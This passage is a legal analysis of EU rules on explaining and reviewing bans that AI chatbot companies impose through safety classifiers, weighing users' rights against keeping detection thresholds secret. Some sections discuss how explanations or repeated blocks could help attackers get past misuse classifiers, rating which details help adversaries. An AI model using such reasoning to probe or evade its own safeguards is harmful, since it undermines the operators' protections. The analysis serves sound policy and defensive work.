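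In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (paragraphs 67 to 76), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely adopted this solution. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the user may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the user needs for effective legal protection. It should not refuse all information and, where possible, should choose a way of informing the user that doesn't harm anyone else's rights.

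Suppose the company sends Elena the expanded notice but withholds the threshold, the flag limit and the results of its removal tests. She suspects that it never ran the tests and complains to a data protection authority. The company has to give the authority the withheld material. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the authority can also demand anything else it needs, such as the logs and the version of the classifier that flagged her. Article 54 binds its staff to professional secrecy. The authority might conclude that the company did run the tests and that Elena needs no more information, or that she should also learn the flag limit.

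This partly answers Langenbucher and Bauer's objection that a company can pick the explanation that makes it look best, because someone with access to the model can now check the explanation. But an authority without staff who can run a neural classifier and interpret the results may have little choice but to believe the company.

Austria's data protection act generally excluded the right of access where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance. A company with an internal policy of never explaining safety bans is in no better position, since it has even less authority than a parliament to settle the question for everyone.

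The judgment leaves unclear when a company must send withheld material to an authority. The Court probably meant only disputes that have already reached an authority or a judge, because it based this duty on an earlier judgment about evidence in court proceedings. Read literally, however, the judgment requires a company to send the material whenever it withholds something, even if the user has not complained. A large AI company could then send a regulator thousands of files that nobody had asked for.

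Courts can also protect secrets during a case. Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive lets them restrict access to documents and hearings and publish a redacted judgment, but at least one individual from each party and the parties' lawyers must have access. These rules apply to lawsuits over the misuse of trade secrets, so in an access dispute they can serve only as a model. They also work better against competitors than against attackers, because an attacker who opened an account under a false name has much less to lose than a company does by breaking a confidentiality order. If a judge in a security case wanted to show the material to the user's lawyer or an independent expert but not to the user, the judge would need a basis for this in national procedural law.

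### Whether the procedure covers security

The Court addressed only trade secrets and third-party data because the Vienna court had asked about those. An AI company could first argue that its security information is a trade secret. It would have difficulty showing that the information has commercial value, as the definition requires, because a threshold's main value lies in stopping attackers rather than earning money. The company could reply that customers pay for a service that criminals can't easily abuse, and that it would have to spend money on retraining if the threshold became known. This argument is plausible for thresholds and account-linking signals, but weak for facts that users can observe themselves, such as which of their messages the system blocked.

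The company might do better to rely directly on the rights and freedoms of others, which Article 15(4) and recital 63 both protect. Recital 63 gives trade secrets as an example, and the Court introduced its own two examples with "in particular" (paragraph 74), so neither list is exhaustive. The victims of a cyberattack have rights to property and to the protection of their own data, and the victims of a biological weapon have a right to life. But the Court wrote about information whose disclosure is "likely" to infringe someone's rights, and the company can't show that explaining Elena's ban is likely to harm anybody just by stating that criminals exist.

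No court has yet confirmed this argument. If one does, the procedure would suit security secrets well, because the company would show the authority the threshold, explain what an attacker could do with it, and let the authority decide whether it may stay secret.

Article 23 of the GDPR offers a firmer basis for secrecy, but it requires legislation. It lets EU or national law restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. A company cannot create such a restriction through its terms of service.

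Ireland has passed a law of this kind. Article 23 refers to the law that binds the controller, so if an AI company's Irish subsidiary is the controller, Irish restrictions could apply to Elena's request from Milan. Section 60 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as published by the Law Reform Commission (2018), restricts these rights to the extent necessary and proportionate for several purposes, including preventing and detecting crime. The wording is not confined to public bodies, so a company could invoke it for flags about malware or weapons, but hardly for flags about spam or an unsupported location, which usually involve no crime.

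Unlike the Austrian rule, section 60 requires an assessment of necessity, which leaves room to consider the individual case. A banned user could still challenge section 60, because Article 23(2) requires a restricting law to contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as the categories of data, safeguards against abuse and storage periods. The section's clause on crime contains none of these. Irish ministers can also make more detailed regulations, including to prevent threats to public safety. They have done so for the Central Bank, health data and various public inquiries, but none of the regulations listed with the act concerns AI services.

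The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus includes stronger protection for trade secrets. This could help companies that cite trade secrets to keep their detection logic secret, but it would not settle how a court should treat security as a reason for secrecy.

### What a flagged air passenger must understand

The most useful judgment on secret detection criteria is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the EU's directive on passenger name records. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with police databases and predetermined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An employee must review every match before the unit passes it on.

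The Court allowed the screening of all passengers on flights to and from countries outside the EU, partly because exempting certain groups would have let people evade the checks (paragraphs 161 and 162).

While the authorities are handling a case, they don't have to tell the passenger the criteria or disclose the programs that apply them (paragraph 210). But they must make sure the passenger understands how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, for example because the criteria may be discriminatory.

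Once the case reaches court, however, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs (paragraph 211). The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where there is a threat to State security.

The rule about understanding applies almost unchanged to a private company. It closely resembles the explanation of "procedure and principles" that the Court later required from Dun & Bradstreet. Elena can understand that repeated flags closed her account without knowing that the limit was ten. The rule on the judge's access also applies, because a court can't weigh secret information it hasn't seen, and because the Court relied on the same Charter right to an effective remedy in both judgments.

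It is less certain that Elena could see everything once she sued. She could argue that if the police must show the criteria in court to a passenger suspected of terrorism, a chatbot company should not be allowed more secrecy. The company could answer that passengers need stronger protection because the state can search and prosecute them, and that *Dun & Bradstreet* expressly lets a judge keep some material from the user. The company's answer fits *Dun & Bradstreet*, the later judgment, better. But a company can't claim the exception for State security merely because some of its users are dangerous.

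The Court also held that the directive rules out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review (paragraph 194). The opacity of AI, it said, might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, which could deprive people of an effective remedy (195). The prohibition depends on the word "pre-determined" in the directive, so it does not apply to safety classifiers, but the concern about remedies does. Even a judge who receives all of a neural network's weights won't know from them why the classifier flagged Elena, so the company should also supply its logs, removal tests and error rates.

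### Secret risk scores in the SyRI case

The Dutch government withheld its criteria even from the judges. It used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) to look for tax fraud, benefit fraud and breaches of labour law. The law allowed the system to link 17 categories of data (Hague District Court, 2020). The risk model added points for each indicator and flagged people whose total reached a cut-off. The resulting risk report could stay in a register for two years without the person's knowledge.

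The government said it kept the model and its indicators secret because citizens could otherwise adjust their conduct. The court recorded this reason (paragraph 6.49) but did not decide whether the fear was justified. It explained that, because of the secrecy, it could not check the government's claim that SyRI merely compared existing records using a simple decision tree.

The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify legislation, but it found the SyRI law incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It did not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report when nobody could verify how the system had produced it. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court also saw a risk that the system would discriminate by linking people to fraud because of their low socio-economic status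 or immigrant background. Officials checked for false positives, but the court found this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote that the government had not persuaded the court that it needed to hide how the model worked. This goes further than the judgment, in which the court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it (paragraph 6.95). A law with better safeguards might therefore have survived. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

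The ruling binds a private company much less directly than *Ligue des droits humains* might. Article 8 of the Convention is addressed to states, and the court reviewed a law rather than a decision about one person. It also expressly left open whether SyRI made Article 22 decisions. Finally, residents couldn't choose whether the government analysed their records, while Elena chose to use a chatbot.

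The same problem of proof arises here, though. An AI company that refuses to show a judge its detection logic has no good way to prove that its explanation is true, and its fear of adversaries is not evidence that it is. A company that tells users less about a detector could compensate with other safeguards, such as prompt human review of every ban and regular inspections by independent experts.

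### Whether hiding a classifier makes it more accurate

Research on strategic classification, which studies people who change a classifier's input to get a better result, shows that secrecy doesn't always help the defender.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 60 out of 100, and applicants can raise their visible score by up to 10 points without becoming any more reliable. If the bank announces a threshold of 70, everyone with a true score of at least 60 can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. Now suppose it keeps the threshold secret and applicants wrongly believe it is 65. Those with true scores from 60 to 64 raise them only to 65, and those from 65 to 69 do nothing, so the bank rejects all of them. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, it wrongly rejects about 10% of applicants.

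Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the price of opacity. It is the error of a classifier people can't see minus the error of one they can, where both classifiers account for strategic behaviour. In the example it is 10 percentage points. They prove a sufficient condition for the price of opacity to be positive, and they recommend transparency when it is.

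The example works only because applicants can gain no more than 10 points. If anyone could add 100 points without effort, no published threshold would separate good applicants from bad ones. Rewording a prompt takes very little effort, so the argument for transparency is weak where a classifier judges only the text. It is stronger for criteria that are hard to fake, such as a verified identity or a client's written permission for a security test. A company can disclose that it considers these, so that honest users know what to provide.

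*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated decisions, where people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the classifier raises the guaranteed upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes, in one case by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ controls the weighting. The factor is 10 when γ is 0.9, but this is a worst-case limit, and a real company wouldn't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. The advantage of openness also depends on how people choose between equally good responses. If they choose whichever hurts the decision-maker most, as real attackers may well do, the limit rises by a comparable amount even when the classifier is public.

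*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains why openness can help. The interests of the decision-maker and the people it classifies are not completely opposed, and people who know the rule respond in ways the decision-maker can predict and use. For example, the decision-maker can occasionally accept everybody, which encourages people to present themselves truthfully. A lender might tolerate this for small loans, but an AI company can't do the same with requests about dangerous pathogens.

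Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates users who start out unsure which classifier they face and update their beliefs after each decision they observe. If the decisions are enough to identify the classifier, the outcome should approach the one expected under full disclosure. Safety classifiers reveal some information every time they block a reply, so a secret threshold may only delay a persistent attacker. A company gains more from secrecy if it also retrains its classifiers often.

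These theorems and simulations don't measure what real attackers learn from an explanation. A company could measure this by giving one group of its own testers the explanations that users would receive, giving another group a bare notice, and comparing how often each group gets past the classifier. A clear difference would give a court the kind of concrete evidence that X lacked in Danny Mekić's case.

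### Which disclosures help whom

The details of detection logic that help an honest user most are usually not the ones that help an adversary most. The ratings below are estimates for a typical ban.

| Information about the ban | Value to an honest user | Value to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The rule the company enforced | High | Very low |
| Whether software decided alone | High | Very low |
| Which kinds of data the software read | High | Low |
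| Which messages it flagged | High | Low to moderate |
| The type of content behind the flags | High | Moderate |
| What would have changed the result | High | Moderate to high |
| The user's own scores | Low | Moderate |
| The number of flags that closes an account | Low | High |
| The threshold for a flag | Low | High |
| The signals that link accounts to each other | Usually low | High |
| The classifier's weights | Very low without an expert | Very high |

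A company therefore has little reason to withhold the first four items, because the rule is usually public already and an adversary knows what they typed. Elena can't begin an appeal without this information. The last four are mostly safe to withhold from her, because she could do little with them.

The real conflict is over the type of content and what would have changed the result. The company can often reduce the risk there by being less precise. If it tells Elena that the content was "mostly CVs and code samples", she knows what to explain and doesn't need to know which phrases raised the score. The company could also drop the statement that her account would have stayed open, because that statement reveals the range in which the flag limit falls. She would lose some of her argument, but she would still know that the CVs caused most of the flags.

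Article 15(4) directly limits the right to a copy of personal data, so the company can argue that giving Elena her own scores would harm others. One old score reveals very little about the detection logic, but hundreds of scores for the same user reveal much more, so an authority has a reason to allow the first request and limit later ones.

The signals used to link accounts can matter to an innocent user. Suppose the company closes Marta's account because its software wrongly matches her to someone it has already banned. She can't dispute the match unless she knows about it. The company can tell her, without listing the technical signals, that it linked her account to another one, and a reviewer can then compare her evidence with those signals. If the reviewer upholds the ban, an authority should examine the signals on her behalf.

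A company may also have a much weaker reason to keep a threshold secret a year after first refusing to disclose it. If it has replaced the classifier by then, the old threshold may no longer help anyone attack the service, although a new version trained on similar data may share the old one's weaknesses.

### Catastrophic misuse and mistaken flags

Secrecy is easiest to defend for classifiers that guard against biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. If a benefit cheat had learned SyRI's indicators, the Dutch state would have lost money but might have recovered some of it. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, and an attacker may need to get past the classifier only once.

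Small improvements in an attacker's chances can matter too. In the earlier example, a classifier that stopped 95% of malicious prompts gave an attacker a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. If an explanation raised each prompt's chance of getting through from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one success would be 88% (1 − 0.90²⁰). The company also can't tell an attacker's request for an explanation from an honest user's, because both claim that the ban was a mistake. For this kind of misuse, a court could reasonably let a company withhold an explanation of what would have changed the result, even without proof that anyone has already exploited one.

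But most people who receive explanations may be innocent. In the hypothetical service where 91% of flags were false, about 91 of every 100 explanations would go to people who, like Elena, were wrongly flagged. Explanations are more important when a classifier is often wrong, so a company that invokes secrecy should be ready to show an authority how many of its flags are correct.

Discrimination is the other strong reason for disclosure, and individual explanations don't reveal it well. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags chemistry questions in Arabic three times as often as the same questions in English. Each student whose Arabic question was flagged would receive an accurate explanation that mentions chemistry, but only figures that compare groups would show the pattern. An authority can check both how often a company wrongly flags messages in each language and how often it misses real misuse.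 The company can publish the first figure without publishing the second, which is the one an attacker would want.

The amount of detail a company discloses can therefore depend on how dangerous the disclosure would be. A user banned for spam can usually get the full explanation, since an adversary who learned from it would only send more spam. A biologist banned over laboratory questions might learn the rule, the dates and the general subject, but not which detail the software flagged. That is enough for the biologist to send proof of employment and describe the project. Because the biologist can't test the company's reasons, an employee who knows the field and has full access to the detection logic should review the ban. The company should also keep the withheld material in case an authority asks for it.

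## Duties that apply without Article 22

A company must provide the explanations and reviews described so far only for Article 22 decisions. Suppose that after Monday's flag, the Lyon tester's account stays open but every request goes through an extra check for ten days. The delay is probably too minor to count as a significant effect, so the tester has no right to human intervention under Article 22(3). The flag is still personal data, so the ordinary rules of the GDPR apply to it. Other EU laws may also require the company to give reasons for a restriction.

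### What the GDPR requires for any flag

The company needs a legal basis under Article 6 to score the tester's messages and store the results. It will usually rely on legitimate interests, which requires that the company has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the tester's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Screening new messages for malware should usually meet this test.

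Keeping a classifier's results for years is harder to justify. If most of its flags are false, the company would mostly be storing unfounded suspicions. OpenAI ends a user's flagged status after a period without risky activity, but it may still keep the flags.

Article 5 requires the company to process personal data fairly, keep it accurate and be able to show that it does both. A classifier that makes far more mistakes in one language than in another may be unfair even if each flag causes only a short delay.

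Under Article 15, the tester can request a copy of the stored flags and scores, and ask who received them and how long the company will keep them. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that such a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data. An entry such as "MAL-2: 0.93" is therefore not enough unless the company explains the code. But the Article 15(1)(h) right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision is aimed at Article 22 decisions, so the tester may not learn what caused the score.

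### Whether a wrong flag is inaccurate data

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. The company could reply that there is nothing to correct, because the classifier did return 0.93 and a probability is not a statement about what the tester intended.

The Article 29 Working Party partly accepts this argument. In its example, a doctor's computer system places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never develops the disease, since it was only an estimate of likelihood. The patient may still add a supplementary statement to the record.

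The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but that candidates can't use the right to correction to change wrong exam answers, because whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which they were collected.

The same flag can be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. If the company keeps the tester's flag only to measure its classifier's error rate, it should keep the original score and mark the result as a false positive. If it uses the flag to decide how to treat the account, an unmarked false positive is misleading, and the company should correct or delete it. The tester also has a stronger case if the company has recorded the score as a factual claim, such as "user attempted a cyberattack", because the client's written permission can disprove that.

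Under Article 18, a tester who disputes a flag can demand that the company store it without using it while the company checks it. The company may keep using the flag if it needs to do so to protect other people's rights, which is plausible for malware but not for spam. If a vendor corrects a score that it has already sent to a customer, Article 19 normally requires it to tell the customer. The Dublin vendor would therefore have to tell the Spanish firm if it corrected Marta's score of 93.

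### Objecting to the processing

If the company relies on legitimate interests, the tester can also object under Article 21 for reasons related to their own situation, such as authorised security work that will keep triggering the classifier. The company must then stop the processing unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that outweigh the tester's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

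Attackers can object too, so a company will usually have compelling grounds to keep screening everyone's new messages. It will be much harder for the company to justify still using an old flag that a reviewer has found wrong.

The right to object does not apply to processing based on a contract. That gives companies a reason to choose the contract as their legal basis, but the Court's strict reading of "necessary" makes it a doubtful basis for monitoring misuse. The company must name its legal basis in its privacy notice, so the tester can check it before objecting.

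None of these rights guarantees that an employee will look at the flag. If the company rejects the request, the tester can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

### Reasons and complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) protects companies as well as people, so a software firm that can't invoke the GDPR may still be able to use the DSA. A service's duties under the DSA depend on its type. Some duties apply to all intermediary services, which broadly transmit, store or help people find information. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have more duties. Online platforms, which also make that information public, have still more.

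The DSA covers a company's enforcement of its own rules as well as action against illegal content. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, "content moderation" includes suspending or terminating an account over information that breaks the terms and conditions.

Under Article 14 of the Digital Services Act, every intermediary service must explain in its terms how it moderates content, including its use of algorithms and human review. It must also enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. Article 12 requires a way for users to contact the company that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, its contact point for EU users is an AI chat, and they can also call a number with an American toll-free prefix. Whether this is enough depends largely on whether a person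 answers the phone or takes over the chat.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The duty covers account bans and partial suspensions of the service imposed because of information the user provided. Logora's *Statement of reasons*, a glossary entry by a moderation software company, lists the required contents, which include the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision, and the ways to challenge the decision. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction takes effect, whereas a user has to request an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Elena would therefore learn about the CVs when she was banned, without having to ask.

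Article 17 fits the other gating actions less well:

- A blocked reply withholds the model's text, not something the user provided.
- A switch to a weaker model for one answer is probably too limited to count as a partial suspension, though removing access to the stronger model for weeks might count.
- An age check or a ban for using the service from an unsupported country concerns who or where the user is, not what they wrote.
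- A refused application for vetted access usually has nothing to do with content the user has stored.

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users at least six months to complain about a restriction, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which may not be made solely by automated means (Article 20(6)). This right to human review doesn't depend on how serious the restriction's effects are, so it can help users whom Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover. Small companies are generally exempt.

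Complaints of this kind appear to correct many mistakes on ordinary platforms. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that the DSA's appeal mechanisms had already restored millions of pieces of content.

Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually free or for a small fee, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of those were default rulings because the platform had not supplied the content, so the figure overstates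 how often the centre found a mistake. An outside body would likewise need to see the conversation to judge a chatbot ban properly.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine, a host or a platform

MLex's *EU services integrating DeepSeek could be violating DSA’s freedom-of-expression rules* (2025) reports that European Commissioner Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in April 2025 that the DSA did not cover standalone language models, but that building one into a platform could bring the whole service within its scope. That November, the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) accepted that AI services may be intermediary services, including platforms or search engines. The Commission may reconsider whether the existing categories are adequate in an evaluation due by November 2027.

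By February 2026, a Commission source was comparing ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct users to websites, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission made its choice and designated ChatGPT as a search engine, in the DSA's "very large" class. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and to minors, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, roughly four times the threshold for designation. ChatGPT was the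 first generative AI service to be designated, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which leaves open how far the designation extends beyond search. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* cites a Politico report that the designation may largely not cover ordinary conversations, and adds that the full decision was still unpublished in early September. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see an argument for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment as a "related system".

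Even a broad designation of ChatGPT as a search engine would do little to help one banned user. A search engine has to assess risks and undergo audits, but the duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply to hosting services and online platforms. To rely on those duties, Marta also needs to show that ChatGPT is a hosting service or an online platform.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because users provide prompts and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them so that they can continue their conversations. Other scholars disagree, because the model produces the text and the user mainly requests information. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the classification depends on the prompts, not the model's answers. Their argument is persuasive for saved chats and uploaded files, which are also what a company usually relies on when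 it bans someone. It is weaker for a service that deletes each prompt after answering it.

Hosts are generally not liable for illegal content that users store with them until they know about it. The Next Web suggests that calling ChatGPT a platform could have extended this protection to text that OpenAI's own model writes. The protection need not cover that text if only users' prompts and files count as hosted.

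Private chats don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because OpenAI doesn't make them available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse reach the same conclusion about chats shared by link, which other users can't search for, but they count public custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and publish, as platform content. OpenAI might argue that these fall under the exception for minor and purely ancillary features in the definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, someone whose public GPT is removed can demand that qualified staff help decide their complaint, but Marta, who was suspended over a private chat, probably can't.

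OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the chat interface as well as search and GPTs. It says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the Act but doesn't specify which ones, so a banned user in the EU has good reason to invoke the article and ask whether it covers her ban. The accompanying data break down OpenAI's restrictions in the EU by violation and detection method, but they count warnings as service suspensions, so they don't show how many users were banned.

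OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision on appeal. Where Articles 17 and 20 apply, they require OpenAI to do both.

Claude can also search the web, so its search function could count as an online search engine under the Commission's reasoning. Only the additional duties depend on the threshold of 45 million users, so a smaller chatbot that meets the definition still has to comply with Articles 12 and 14 of the Digital Services Act.

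### The AI Act's right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the decision-making procedure. De Cooman stresses the second requirement in a commentary on the SCHUFA judgment.

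Article 86 of the AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It could apply to a ban that a moderator properly reviewed, as long as the moderator relied on the output of a high-risk AI system. But it gives no right to human review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

Most safety classifiers fall outside Article 86 of the AI Act because it covers only systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The list includes certain uses in education, employment, credit and migration, but not deciding who may use a chatbot. Its entries on law enforcement concern systems used by or for public authorities, so they don't cover a company that predicts crimes for its own purposes.

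A classifier can still become high-risk if it is used differently. If Elena's employer used the flags to monitor her behaviour at work and then dismissed her, the employment entry could apply, and the employer would have to give her the explanation.

It is less clear whether identity and age checks are high-risk. The annex excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so matching a selfie to a passport is normally not high-risk. But it includes systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive or protected characteristics. Age is a protected characteristic in EU equality law, so an adult could argue that Article 86 applies when a selfie check mistakes them for a child. No court appears to have decided this.

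The right in Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the May 2026 agreement postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028. The right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. Someone could still argue that the delay doesn't affect Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the rules on high-risk systems.

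### Reasons owed to business users

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that reach consumers through an online intermediary, such as traders on a marketplace or developers in an app store. An intermediary that restricts or suspends a business user must give its reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it ends the whole service, it must give its reasons at least 30 days in advance, with exceptions such as repeated violations of its terms.

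Suppose the Spanish firm offers its coding assistant to consumers through an AI company's app catalogue, and a classifier leads the AI company to remove it. The firm could demand reasons under this regulation even though it has no rights under Article 22. If the firm only buys access to a model and sells the assistant on its own website, the regulation doesn't apply, because the AI company isn't connecting the firm with consumers. The regulation also doesn't help the Lyon tester, who uses the model as a tool.

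In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer platform rules cover much of the same ground. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the June draft that also dealt with automated decisions, refers to repealing "provisions" of the regulation and lists it among the laws to be amended, so part of it may survive. Businesses can still rely on the regulation until the Omnibus becomes law.

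### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Explanation owed | Human review owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Living people | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, in advance and on request | Yes, on request, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides |
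| GDPR, ordinary rules | Living people | Any processing of personal data, including storing a flag | The purposes, the recipients and a copy of the data | None |
| DSA, Articles 12 and 14 | People and companies using an intermediary service | Providing the service | General terms on moderation, algorithms and human review | None for individual decisions, but contact can't be solely automated |
| DSA, Article 17 | People and companies using a hosting service | A restriction based on information the user provided | A statement of reasons, including any use of automation | None |
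| DSA, Articles 20 and 21 | People and companies using an online platform, unless a small company runs it | A complaint about a moderation decision | A reasoned decision on the complaint | Yes, with qualified staff; an outside body can also consider the dispute |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a listed high-risk system | A significant adverse decision based on its output, even if a person took part | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
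| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Businesses that reach consumers through an intermediary | A restriction, suspension or termination | A statement of reasons, normally 30 days before termination | No express right, but larger intermediaries must handle complaints and offer mediation |
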